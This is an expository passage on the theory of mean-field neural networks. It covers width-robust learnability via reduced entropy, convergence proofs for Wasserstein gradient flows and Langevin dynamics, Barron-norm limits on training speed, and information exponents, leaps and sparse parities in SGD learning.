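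### A clover leaf of neurons

If a network has two inputs and no biases in its hidden layer, we can plot each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its two input weights. Independent Gaussian weights form a round cloud. In an experiment with a bounded, piecewise linear activation and unlimited training data, the neurons of a wide trained network instead formed a clover-leaf shape, which shows the learned π.

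The researchers then froze this network and trained 2,048 new neurons, each independently of the others, to fit the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. Plotted together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network assembled from them had nearly the same loss as the original.

Physicists call this property self-consistency. The distribution of neurons determines the network's output, and a single neuron's response to that output reproduces the same distribution. If the frozen network had the wrong distribution, such as a rounder cloud, the new neurons would not reproduce it. The experiment illustrates the idea but is not a demanding test of it, because with two inputs the neurons have only a plane to cover.

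### How independent neurons can work together

A mean-field model can represent functions that require different neurons to complement each other, even though its neurons are independent. For example, the triangular bump σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1) needs three kinds of neurons in the right proportions. If π assigns probability 1/4 to 4σ(x + 1), 1/2 to −4σ(x) and 1/4 to 4σ(x − 1), the average is exactly the bump.

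If we draw 10,000 neurons independently from π, we get about 2,500, 5,000 and 2,500 of the three kinds, and the height of the bump at x = 0 is typically within 0.02 of the correct value. The draws can be independent because π already contains the proportions. The neurons are independent only given π, which can be as complicated as the task requires.

Training can produce such a distribution because every neuron responds to the error of the whole network. E and Wojtowytsch note that the neurons interact only through the function f they jointly compute. Once enough neurons have removed one part of the error, that part no longer affects how the others move.

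In a deep network, the neurons of a layer can form groups with different roles, and the weight between two neurons can depend on their groups. For example, a layer of 50 gates in a logical circuit could correspond to 50 groups of neurons, each as large as we like.

### Learning at infinite and polynomial width

The sampling argument shows that finite two-layer networks can approximate any function that an infinitely wide one represents. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) prove a counterpart for networks of any fixed depth, and their result also covers learning from examples.

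The inputs are strings of d signs, all 2ᵈ of them equally likely, and the target takes values between −1 and 1. Every hidden layer has m neurons with a bounded activation, and the output is an average over the last hidden layer. Learning is Bayesian, with a Gaussian prior on the weights. After seeing n examples, the learner multiplies the prior density of each set of weights by exp(−mβL̂), where L̂ is the mean squared error on the examples and β sets how heavily errors count. Normalising gives the Gibbs posterior, from which the learner draws a network.

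Vaintrob and Hänni measure the complexity of a target by its reduced entropy. Let p be the probability that a network of width m drawn from the prior has a mean squared error of at most ε over all inputs. As m grows, p falls roughly like e^(−sm), and the reduced entropy is the rate

s = lim sup −(1/m) log p.

The quantity s measures how improbable it is that random neurons fit the target well, in nats per neuron (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If a good fit required every neuron to have a property that only one random neuron in a thousand has, then p would be 1000^(−m) and s would be about 6.9.

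For two-layer networks, Sanov's theorem implies that the reduced entropy is essentially the smallest relative entropy between the distribution of neurons π and the prior, over all π whose function has an error of at most ε. For a standard normal prior, this relative entropy is half the second moment of π, minus the entropy of π, plus a constant. The second moment also gives the Barron norm, and the entropy term lowers the relative entropy of spread-out distributions.

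The theorem concerns a family of targets, one for each d, and a fixed depth. It proves that four statements are equivalent:

- The infinitely wide learner achieves a small error on new inputs from a number of examples that is polynomial in d.
- A learner whose width is polynomial in d achieves a small error from polynomially many examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with a small error.
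- The reduced entropy of the target is at most polynomial in d.

For this learner, the existence of a small network guarantees learning from a moderate amount of data. This is not very surprising at polynomial width, since Barron's 1994 bound implies the same for a learner that picks the best network from a finite grid. The new result is that the guarantee also holds for an infinitely wide mean-field network. It fails for an infinitely wide lazy network, because kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities, which small networks can compute.

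### Why plain sampling is not enough

To get from low reduced entropy to a small network, the proof has to reduce an infinitely wide network to polynomial width. With one hidden layer, we could simply draw neurons from the learned distribution. Suppose d = 100 and no neuron contributes more than 10 in absolute value. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.4 million draws are enough for an error of at most 0.1 at all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs at once, because the number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

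This sampling argument fails with more hidden layers. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the first layer's m outputs, divided by √m instead of m. Independent random weights of size 1 therefore contribute a term of order 1 that depends on all m neurons. If we keep only finitely many of infinitely many neurons, this term changes completely. Training also shapes the distribution we would sample from, so information about the target could be spread thinly over very many directions, most of which a small sample would miss.

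Vaintrob and Hänni deal with this by separating active from lazy directions. A neuron's output φ is a vector with one entry for each of the 2ᵈ inputs. Averaging φ(x)φ(x′) over the neurons in a layer gives a kernel whose eigenvalues measure how strongly the outputs vary in each direction. Because the activation is bounded by 1, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 directions can have an eigenvalue of 0.001 or more, however large d is. With a cutoff of λ = 0.001, these directions are active and the rest are lazy.

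The proof samples neurons from the trained network, preserving what they compute in the active directions and replacing their trained values in the lazy directions with new draws from the prior.

The second step is safe because training has hardly changed the distribution in the lazy directions. Write the trained density as the prior density times e^(−g), up to normalisation, and let c be the average size of the gradient of g in the lazy directions. The prior has a standard deviation of at most √λ in each of these directions, so g hardly varies over the range that matters. For any bounded quantity that depends on a neuron's values at p inputs, with slope at most 1 in each value, the replacement changes the average by at most

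p√λ c.

With p = 2, λ = 10⁻⁶ and c = 10, this is 0.02.

The bound is useful only if c is not too large, and low reduced entropy ensures this. If reaching an error of ε₋ takes s nats per neuron, then the β that brings the average error down to a slightly larger value ε is at most s/(ε − ε₋). For s = 50 and a gap ε − ε₋ of 0.1, β is at most 500. From this and related bounds, Vaintrob and Hänni show that c is at most polynomial in s, d and the inverse of the gap.

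The construction gives a network of polynomial width that is close to the infinitely wide one at every input, not just on average. The learned function is therefore close to a class of functions with polynomially many parameters. As in Barron's trade-off between width and data, a polynomial number of examples is enough to make the training error a reliable estimate of the error on new inputs.

### Cloning a narrow network

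In the opposite direction, Vaintrob and Hänni start from a network of small width k that computes the target and show that the reduced entropy is low. They replace each of the k neurons in a layer with m/k clones and divide the weights between hidden layers by √(m/k), so the resulting network of width m computes exactly the same function. With k = 100 and m = 1,000,000, each neuron has 10,000 clones and each weight between hidden layers is a hundredth of the original.

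An exact copy has probability zero under the prior, so the proof allows small deviations. For each neuron, it fixes at most d + k + 1 numbers to within a small tolerance ρ. These are the neuron's d input weights if it is in the first layer, its output weight if it is in the last, and otherwise its average weight from each of the k groups in the previous layer. All other combinations of weights stay random. They would cancel if all the clones in a group had the same output, and the clones' outputs are nearly the same, so these combinations have little effect.

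Fixing one number to within ρ takes about log(1/ρ) nats, plus an amount that depends on how large the number is. For d = k = 100 and ρ = 0.001, the log(1/ρ) terms add up to about 1,400 nats per neuron, regardless of how many neurons the wide network has. The proof needs a much smaller ρ, but the number of nats remains polynomial in k and d.

Cloning also shows that a target with high reduced entropy cannot be learned from few examples. A network with about n neurons can memorise any n examples. By cloning it, the learner can fit them with a posterior that differs from the prior by at most polynomially many nats per neuron in n and d. If this posterior gives substantial probability to networks that are accurate on all inputs, the prior probability of such networks cannot be too small, so the target's reduced entropy is at most polynomial.

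### Depth, activations and the Gibbs posterior

The exponents in these polynomials grow in proportion to the depth, because each layer can multiply the errors from the others by a polynomial factor. If each layer contributed a factor of d³, for example, every additional layer would multiply the bound by a million when d = 100. The theorem is therefore of little use for estimating the width or the number of examples that a deep network needs in practice. Vaintrob and Hänni suggest reading it loosely as "learnable if and only if computed by a small circuit", but they don't state this as a theorem because their bounds are too coarse to distinguish circuits of different depths.

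The activation has to be bounded, which excludes ReLU. In an average over m neurons, a single ReLU neuron whose input and output weights are both of size √m contributes order 1. Under a Gaussian prior, such weights add a number of nats proportional to m, which is a constant when divided by the number of neurons, so low reduced entropy does not rule them out. A computation could then depend on one particular neuron, which a random sample of neurons would almost certainly miss. If the activation never exceeds 1, a neuron with an output weight of √m contributes at most 1/√m.

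Vaintrob and Hänni compare infinite width only with polynomial width and leave the widths in between to a companion paper. They rely on earlier work for the existence of the mean-field limit for deep networks. Their theorem is about the number of examples, not computing time. Drawing a network from the Gibbs posterior may take exponentially long, and they do not claim that gradient descent, or any other practical training method, produces such a draw.

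## How universality enters proofs that training succeeds

In practice, people train networks by gradient descent instead of drawing them from a Gibbs posterior. For mean-field models, several theorems show that if gradient descent converges, it converges to a network with the smallest possible loss. Their proofs use the universal approximation theorem in one step. The theorems assume that training converges, and proving this is most of the difficulty.

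### Training as a moving distribution

Let the loss be half the mean squared error,

R(π) = ½ E(f(x) − f*(x))²,

where f is the mean-field model with distribution π, f* is the target, and E is the average over inputs. The effect of a single neuron on the loss depends on the correlation between its feature and the error,

g(w, b) = E[(f(x) − f*(x)) σ(w·x + b)].

If g(w, b) is positive, the network's output tends to be too high where this feature is active, and lowering the neuron's output weight reduces the loss. Gradient descent with very small steps moves each neuron according to

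da/dt = −g(w, b) and d(w, b)/dt = −a∇g(w, b).

Both equations come from the function V(a, w, b) = a·g(w, b), because each neuron moves in the direction in which V falls fastest. We can picture V as a landscape and the neurons as particles that slide downhill. All neurons share the same landscape, but it depends on f, so it changes as they move. For the distribution as a whole, the motion is

∂π/∂t = div(π∇V).

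The right side is the net flow of neurons into each point of the weight space. Neurons never appear, disappear or jump.

Mathematicians call this motion a Wasserstein gradient flow. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn one into the other. The flow is the path of steepest descent for the loss under this distance.

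The loss is a convex function of π, since the output of a mixture of two distributions is the corresponding average of their outputs. If π is not optimal, mixing in a little of a better distribution lowers the loss. But mixing puts neurons in new places, and gradient descent can only move existing neurons, so it can get stuck at a distribution that is not optimal.

For example, let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussians and the target be x₂. Suppose every output weight is zero and every input weight vector points along x₁. The network outputs zero, and since x₂ is independent of every feature, g is zero for every neuron. The output weights therefore stay at zero, so the input weights don't move either, and the loss stays at 1/2. If there were also ReLU neurons with w = (0, 1) and b = 0, they would have g = −1/2, and their output weights would start growing at once.

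### Why full coverage leaves no error

Suppose that training has come to rest and that π covers all directions and biases, meaning that every small region of values (w, b) contains some neurons. Each neuron's output weight has stopped changing, so g is zero at every neuron and, by continuity, everywhere. The error is then uncorrelated with every feature, and therefore with every weighted sum of features. For every finite two-layer network h,

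E[(f(x) − f*(x)) h(x)] = 0.

If the target is continuous and the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region, the universal approximation theorem lets us choose h as close as we like to the error f − f*. The left side then approaches E(f(x) − f*(x))², so the mean squared error must be zero. For ReLU, it is enough to cover all directions of the vector (w, b), because lengthening this vector only multiplies the feature by a constant.

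Cybenko's proof of universality contains nearly the same step. In the training proof, the signed measure is the distribution of inputs, weighted by the error at each input.

This argument uses only the qualitative theorem of 1989 to 1993, not Barron's rate or the Barron norm. The network h appears in the proof but is not the network we train, so it doesn't matter if h needs 10²⁰ neurons or enormous weights.

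A network of finite width covers only finitely many features. When training no longer changes a network of 10,000 neurons, the error is uncorrelated with their 10,000 features, but it can still be large on a continuous distribution of inputs. On n training examples, however, the error consists of only n numbers, so it must be zero once training no longer changes n neurons whose features are linearly independent on those examples.

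### Neurons that grow without bound

We can't expect the neurons to cover every direction at the end of training, because when the target is made up of a few neurons, successful training tends to align the network's neurons with them and leave most directions empty. In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) instead use coverage at the start of training. Their theorem requires homogeneity (a scaling property) and a condition on the initial distribution, and it assumes that the flow converges in Wasserstein distance.

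ReLU is homogeneous, so doubling a, w and b multiplies both the neuron's output and V by 4. Along any ray from the origin, V therefore keeps falling, keeps rising or stays at zero. A neuron's squared size N = a² + |w|² + b² changes at the rate −4V, so if V stays below −ηN, N grows at least as fast as e^(4ηt). For sigmoids, V scales only with the output weight, so doubling a doubles V, and a² changes at the rate −2V.

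Now suppose the flow converges to a distribution that is not optimal. A distribution is optimal when V is nowhere negative and is zero wherever there are neurons. So V must be negative in some directions, and we can choose a region of directions where it lies below a fixed negative level. Neurons at the edge of this region move downhill, into the region. Late in training the landscape hardly changes, so neurons in the region stay there and grow forever. This contradicts convergence, which requires the average squared size of the neurons to stay bounded.

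*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) calls such a region an escape region and gives a short form of the estimate. If an escape region contains 1% of the neurons and V stays below −0.1 along their paths, the average of a² over the whole network is at least 0.002 times the elapsed time, so the average eventually exceeds any bound.

The argument only works if the region contains some neurons. For ReLU-type models, Chizat and Bach therefore require the initial neurons to form a barrier between a small sphere around the origin and a large one, so that every continuous path between them meets the barrier. Weight vectors of length 1 in all directions satisfy this condition. Training moves neurons continuously, so it can deform the barrier but cannot open a gap in it, and at every finite time there are still neurons in every direction.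 For sigmoids, a suitable initialization sets all output weights to zero and spreads the input weights and biases over all values.

No finite set of neurons can form such a barrier. The theorem still applies to finite networks in the limit, since their loss approaches its minimum as width and training time go to infinity, in either order. It gives no estimate of the width or training time needed. In a small experiment with a target made of four ReLU neurons, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

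ReLU itself needs extra care because the slope of V jumps at neurons with w = 0 and b = 0, where the flow is not well defined. Chizat and Bach proved their result for a different parametrization of the same functions, with fixed signs for the output weights and each input weight replaced by its signed square. Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks*, handled the usual parametrization by noting that

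|w|² + b² − a²

stays constant for every neuron during training. If it starts out nonnegative, a neuron can never reach the points that cause trouble, where w and b vanish but a does not. His proof also needs a smooth distribution of inputs, which rules out a finite training set.

Petit and colleagues extend the escape argument to GELU and SiLU, two smooth activations that behave like ReLU for large inputs, and to a single attention layer with many heads. They also allow Gaussian initial weights and correct one of the 2018 proofs for bounded activations. All of their results still assume convergence.

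### More layers and non-convex losses

Chizat and Bach's proof compares the limit only with other distributions of neurons, and universality comes in afterwards, to show that the smallest loss is zero. Pham and Nguyen (2021), in *Global Convergence of Three-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime*, instead built their proof around universality, which let them treat non-convex losses and networks with two hidden layers.

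During training, the weight from a neuron in the first hidden layer to a neuron in the second changes at a rate proportional to the correlation between the first neuron's feature and an error signal at the second neuron. If all these weights have stopped changing and the first layer covers every feature, the signal is uncorrelated with every feature, and universality implies that its average is zero at every input x. The signal is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, multiplied by the slopes of the later activations and by the second neuron's output weight. The slope of an activation such as tanh is never zero, so as long as some output weights are nonzero, the derivative of the loss must also average to zero at every x.

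For a convex loss, this means the loss is at its minimum. Convexity is not essential if the label is a function of x and the derivative of the loss vanishes only where the loss is zero. The loss e²/(1 + e²), where e is the error, is not convex but has this property. To prevent the output weights from all shrinking to zero, Pham and Nguyen require the network to start with a lower loss than it would have with an output layer of zeros. The loss never rises during training, so the network cannot end up in that state.

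A topological argument shows that first-layer coverage persists for any finite time. The argument is easiest to see when each neuron has a single weight. Suppose the initial values cover the whole line, and every weight has moved by less than 5. A weight that started at −100 is still below −95, and one that started at 100 is still above 95. The final value depends continuously on the initial one, so by the intermediate value theorem the weights still take every value in between. When each neuron has many weights, a theorem from algebraic topology replaces the intermediate value theorem.

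In the limit of infinite time, the distances need not stay bounded and coverage can fail. Pham and Nguyen get around this by assuming that even the fastest rate of change among the weights between the hidden layers tends to zero. Late in training, the error signal is then nearly uncorrelated with every feature in the first layer, which still contains all features at that time. As time goes to infinity, the signal becomes uncorrelated with all of them, including those that the limiting network no longer has.

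Uniform rest is a demanding condition. If one first-layer neuron in a million has weights that keep changing at speed 1, the average speed is only 10⁻⁶, but the condition still fails. Pham and Nguyen also prove that the network cannot reach the global minimum without uniform rest. Checking the condition in advance is therefore about as hard as proving that training succeeds.

The same two researchers extended the result to any number of layers in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Pham, 2021). With four or more layers of weights, independent initial weights no longer work in this scaling, because each neuron in a middle layer averages over a huge number of independent weights and these averages all come out the same. If the initial biases are constant, all the weights of a middle layer in common architectures shift by the same amount,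 so the layer effectively has a single trainable parameter. The variety of features in the first layer does not reach the later layers.

Nguyen and Pham therefore start from specially correlated weights with a property they call bidirectional diversity, which carries the variety through to the second-last layer. Training preserves this diversity at every finite time. Practitioners normally draw initial weights independently, so the theorem assumes an unusual initialization.

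### The assumption of convergence

If the flow converges in Wasserstein distance, the limiting distribution has a finite second moment, so for ReLU the function it represents belongs to Barron space. By the theorem, this function has the smallest possible loss, which is zero for a continuous target, so the target must agree with it on the data. The distance from a circle has an infinite Barron norm on a disk around the circle. If the inputs fill such a disk, the flow cannot converge in this sense, and the theorem never applies to this target. The stationary-point argument does not use the Barron norm, but the norm still limits the targets for which training can converge.

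Wojtowytsch found a weaker condition that also covers targets outside Barron space. He proved that the landscape V always converges along some sequence of times. Under technical conditions, the loss tends to its minimum if and only if every such sequence gives the same limit. The proof rules out a single nonzero limit for V, because the second moment of π would then grow exponentially, whereas it always grows more slowly than t.

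It is an open question whether the limit is unique in general, and Wojtowytsch considers it one of the most relevant in theoretical machine learning. One of the technical conditions excludes landscapes with flat spots at too many different heights. He verified this condition for two inputs and found signs that it may fail for eight or more. Even when the loss tends to its minimum, it is not known whether the neurons converge.

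Nor do these theorems give a rate, which also limits what they establish about finite networks. Up to time T, Pham and Nguyen bound the difference between a finite network's weights and those of the mean-field model by about

e^(K(1 + Tᴷ))/√m,

where m is the smaller of the two widths, K is an unspecified constant, and the learning rate is very small. With K = 1 and T = 10, the numerator is about 60,000, so the bound falls below 1 only for widths above 3.6 billion. Real networks follow the mean-field model much more closely, and in earlier experiments by Nguyen a width of about 1,000 was typically enough. But without a bound on how long training takes, we cannot choose T, and so cannot derive a sufficient width.

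Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, call the 2018 theorem a partial guarantee and prove a convergence rate for a restricted case. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, all output weights are positive, and the target is itself an infinitely wide ReLU network. The initial and target distributions of neurons must both have smooth densities that stay above a positive constant in every direction, and the initial loss must be small. Under these conditions, the loss falls at least as fast as a negative power of the training time t.

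For inputs with 100 coordinates, their theorem requires about 50 derivatives of the densities, and the loss then falls roughly like t^(−2), with unspecified constants. Here the neurons must cover every direction with at least some fixed density, because the guaranteed speed of training is proportional to the lowest density in any direction. Much of the proof shows that this lowest density stays away from zero.

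In experiments with two input coordinates and 800 neurons, training always reached the target, even from starting points the theorem does not cover. But Safran and Shamir had constructed finite ReLU networks with strict local minima, so some condition on the starting point may be unavoidable. The survey *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a general proof of global convergence for flows of this kind as out of reach.

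### Training with noise

Adding random noise to every step makes it possible to prove convergence instead of assuming it. In mean-field Langevin dynamics, each neuron slides down the landscape while independent Gaussian noise shakes it, and a penalty on the weights keeps it from drifting away. The distribution then follows

∂π/∂t = div(π∇(V + λ|θ|²/2)) + τΔπ,

where θ stands for (a, w, b), λ is the strength of the penalty, and τ, the temperature, is the strength of the noise. The term τΔπ spreads the neurons out, as heat spreads through a metal plate. This is the Wasserstein gradient flow of a new objective,

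R(π) + (λ/2) × (second moment of π) − τ × (entropy of π).

The noise puts some neurons everywhere, so at a stationary point V + λ|θ|²/2 + τ log π must be constant everywhere. This is exactly the condition for a minimum of the new objective, which has only one minimum because it is strictly convex. The argument doesn't need homogeneity or a special initial distribution, and it uses universality only to show how small the loss could be without the extra terms.

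Hu and colleagues proved in 2019 that the distribution converges to this minimum under suitable conditions, and exponentially fast if the noise is strong enough. Wojtowytsch, who summarises their result, notes that ordinary stochastic gradient descent has a different kind of noise, whose size and direction depend on the data and the current weights.

The minimum of the new objective is not the minimum of the loss. With a bounded activation, the stationary distribution is proportional to

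exp(−[a·g(w, b) + λ(a² + |w|² + b²)/2]/τ).

For given w and b, the output weight a is then Gaussian with mean −g(w, b)/λ, so the network computes

f(x) = −(1/λ) × (average of g(w, b) σ(w·x + b)).

If the error were uncorrelated with every feature, g would be zero and so would f. The trained network therefore has some error unless the target is zero. If the target is an eigenfunction, with eigenvalue κ, of the kernel that the trained features define, the network misses a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of it, or about 9% for λ = 0.001 and κ = 0.01.

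The temperature affects which features the network learns. In the stationary distribution, the density of neurons at (w, b) is proportional to

exp([g(w, b)²/λ − λ(|w|² + b²)]/(2τ)),

so features that correlate with the remaining error become more common. At a high temperature this preference is weak, and the features stay close to a fixed Gaussian distribution, much as in a kernel method.

Lowering τ and λ together brings the minimum of the new objective closer to that of the loss, but it can make convergence extremely slow. In a fixed landscape with noise of temperature τ, a neuron typically takes a time of order e^(h/τ) to cross a barrier of height h. For h = 1, this time is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and about 485 million at τ = 0.05.

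## How long training takes and what it finds

The convergence theorems give no rate, and for some targets no good rate is possible. Wojtowytsch and E proved that training can be extremely slow regardless of the network's width or the number of training samples. Their proof relies on the fact that training raises the Barron norm only slowly, while some functions of bounded slope need a huge norm to be approximated well.

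### A speed limit from the Barron norm

Let N(t) be the second moment of the neurons' distribution at training time t, and let R(t) be the loss that training reduces. Time here means the number of gradient steps multiplied by the step size, in the mean-field scaling. As in the earlier bound on the second moment, the mean squared distance that the neurons move between times s and t is at most t − s times the drop in the loss, so

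√N(t) ≤ √N(s) + √((t − s)(R(s) − R(t))).

The loss never increases and is never negative, so it converges. If we choose s late enough, R(s) − R(t) is as small as we like for every later t. Dividing the inequality by √t then shows that N(t)/t tends to zero.

The Barron norm is at most N times a constant that depends only on d, so it also grows more slowly than t. But E and Wojtowytsch had shown that for some targets with slope at most 1, the mean squared error of networks with Barron norm Q falls no faster than about Q^(−4/(d−2)). Late in training Q is smaller than t, so the error on new inputs falls no faster than about t^(−4/(d−2)). More precisely, for any γ > 4/(d−2) and any constant C, the error exceeds Ct^(−γ) at arbitrarily late times.

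For d = 10 the exponent is 0.5, and dividing the error by ten takes 100 times as long. For d = 42 it is 0.1, and the same improvement takes ten billion times as long. The result holds for any Lipschitz activation and for inputs spread uniformly over the cube. It covers training on n samples as well as on the full distribution, because the number of samples does not affect the bound on N. But it concerns one specially constructed target and the limit of long training, so the error could still fall quickly to a useful level before it slows down.

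A one-variable example shows why training is slow. Suppose gradient flow minimises F(x) = x^(−α) from x = 1. F has no minimum at any finite x, so x grows without bound while the slope flattens, and F falls only like t^(−α/(α+2)). For α = 0.2, that is t^(−1/11). Training behaves similarly when the target lies outside Barron space, because no distribution of neurons with a finite second moment represents such a target.

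Smoother targets can also be slow. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, proved that for every r < d/2 there is a target with r continuous derivatives whose error falls no faster than about

t^(−4r/(d−2r)).

Setting r = 1 gives the earlier rate. For d = 42, reducing the error tenfold takes about 56,000 times as long when r = 2 and 40 times as long when r = 5. The proof first shows that, for some functions with r continuous derivatives, the root-mean-square error of networks with Barron norm Q falls no faster than about Q^(−2r/(d−2r)). A function with fewer than d/2 continuous derivatives therefore need not belong to Barron space. For activations such as z², which get steeper as z grows, Na and Yang obtain a somewhat larger exponent, but only for networks of finite width.

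### A Barron target and a non-Barron target

Wojtowytsch and E tested the effect of dimension on ReLU networks with 1,500 neurons. They trained them by gradient descent on 20,000 points drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ and estimated the error on 100,000 new points. The Barron target was the difference between the distances from two fixed points, a and −a. The non-Barron target was

max(x₁ − a₁, …, x_d − a_d) − max(−x₁ − a₁, …, −x_d − a_d).

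They scaled both to a root-mean-square size of about 1.

For the Barron target, the loss curves in different dimensions were almost the same, and the error fell at least as fast as t^(−1.5). Up to about t = 7, neurons that correlated with the target grew rapidly and the others shrank. After that, the neurons mostly changed direction, while the norm hardly changed. For the non-Barron target, training became noticeably slower as the dimension rose. With only 4,000 samples and d = 250, the training loss for this target fell quickly, but the error on new points increased.

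The two targets differ in steepness as well as in Barron norm. The non-Barron target has to become steeper as d grows to keep its size near 1. Its typical slope is about 4 for d = 30 and 13 for d = 250, while the Barron target's stays near 1.7. The steeper slope may therefore cause part of the slowdown. In another experiment, with a single ReLU neuron as the target, the trained network's error fell roughly like t^(−2) in every dimension, whereas the error of a model with random fixed features fell more slowly as d increased.

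### Finding one unknown direction

A small Barron norm removes this speed limit but does not guarantee fast learning. Suppose the target is φ(u·x), where φ is a fixed function of one variable, u is an unknown unit vector and the inputs are standard Gaussian. A moderate number of neurons that point along u can approximate this function in any dimension, but training has to find u.

A random unit vector w has an overlap q = w·u of about 1/√d with the right direction u, or 0.1 for d = 100. The strength of the gradient towards u depends on the expansion of φ in Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are mutually uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The correlation between the degree-j polynomials of w·x and u·x is proportional to qʲ. If the first nonconstant term in this expansion has degree k, a small overlap therefore lowers the loss by an amount of order qᵏ, and the gradient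 towards u is of order q^(k−1).

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, call k the information exponent. It is 1 for ReLU and z³, 2 for z², and 3 for z³ − 3z, so subtracting a linear function from z³ can raise the exponent from 1 to 3. They studied a single neuron with the same φ as its activation, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that uses each sample once. Up to logarithmic factors, the neuron needs about d samples if k is 1 or 2, and d^(k−1) if k is at least 3.

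We can recover this power with a short calculation. With a step size of η/d, one step increases q by about (η/d)q^(k−1) on average. But the gradient from a single sample has length about √d and points mostly in irrelevant directions. Rescaling w to length 1 after the step therefore shrinks q by a fraction of about η²/d. For the signal to win, η must be below about q^(k−2), which is d^(−(k−2)/2) at the start. The number of steps needed to double q is then

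d/(ηq^(k−2)) = d × d^((k−2)/2) × d^((k−2)/2) = d^(k−1).

One of the last two factors comes from the weak signal and the other from the small steps that the noise requires.

For d = 1,000 and k = 3, this initial search takes about a million samples, ignoring constants. Once the overlap is substantial, about a thousand more bring it close to 1. Ben Arous and colleagues assume that the average loss depends only on q and falls as q rises from 0 to 1, that the weight vector keeps length 1, and that q starts positive. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a similar lower bound, of order d^(max(k−1,1)) steps, for ordinary SGD on two-layer networks, without the rescaling.

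The number of samples needed depends on the algorithm as well as the target. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) reduced it from d^(k−1) to about d^(k/2) by running SGD on a smoothed loss, in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*. This matches the lower bound for methods that use the labels only through their correlations with functions of x.

Transforming the labels can help much more. If z is Gaussian and y = z³ − 3z, then y is uncorrelated with z, but the average of y³z is 324. Cubing the labels therefore lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve.

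SGD can transform the labels by itself if it uses the same sample twice. The first step moves the weights by an amount proportional to y, so the second gradient contains higher powers of y. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) uses this effect to prove that repeating data lets SGD overcome the limit set by the information exponent. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) obtains sample and time bounds for two-layer networks that depend on the generative exponent instead. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), SGD with reused batches needs a number of samples linear in d, up to logarithmic factors, when φ is a polynomial. This requires suitable hyperparameters. If the learning rate is poorly chosen, the number of samples depends on the information exponent again.

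### Staircases and leaps

When a function depends on several directions, learning one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare functions of d random signs that depend on only a few unknown coordinates z₁, z₂ and so on. For the staircase function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, a network can detect z₁ at once from its correlation with the labels. Neurons that already respond to z₁ then have a strong gradient towards z₂, and z₃ and z₄ follow in the same way. The single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has no intermediate steps, so the network has to find all four coordinates together.

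The leap of a function measures this difference. We add the function's products one at a time and count how many new coordinates each one brings in. The leap is the largest of these counts, using the order that makes this largest count as small as possible. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD with fresh samples needs about d^(max(leap−1,1)) steps, up to logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Steps for d = 100, ignoring constants |
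|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

All four targets depend on the same four coordinates, so small networks with moderate norms can represent each of them. The intermediate terms don't help a kernel method, because the resources it needs depend on the highest degree, which is four for every target.

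The conjecture covers fully connected networks with rotationally symmetric initial weights, and it excludes a negligible set of coefficients for which terms cancel. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) had already shown that a leap of 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn in about d steps. For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues prove a version for a restricted class of targets, using two-layer networks with smooth activations and Gaussian inputs. They train the two layers separately and constrain the gradient steps. With Gaussian inputs, a Hermite polynomial of degree k in one coordinate has leap k, the same as its information exponent.

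One experiment used ordinary SGD to train 300 neurons on a target in dimension d = 100, built from products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, each containing the one before. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found the next group of coordinates.

### Sparse parities

A k-sparse parity is the product of k unknown signs out of d. With d = 100 and k = 4 there are about 3.9 million of them, and any two are uncorrelated. By Barron's orthogonality argument against fixed features, a function of mean square 1 can have a correlation above δ with at most 1/δ² of them. Each entry of the gradient is a correlation between the labels and a function determined by the current weights. So if the entries are accurate only to within δ, a network with too few different features cannot distinguish most parities from noise.

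In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) turn this argument into a lower bound on the network's effective width, the number of dimensions needed to approximate all the neurons' outputs to a given precision. Near-copies of a neuron therefore count only once. The bound applies to learners that leave the first layer unchanged when every gradient entry reads as zero. In the sharpest version, which ignores the signs of the initial weights, the required effective width is of order d^(k−1)δ², up to logarithms and factors that depend on k. If the relevant coordinates are known in advance, a network needs only about k neurons.

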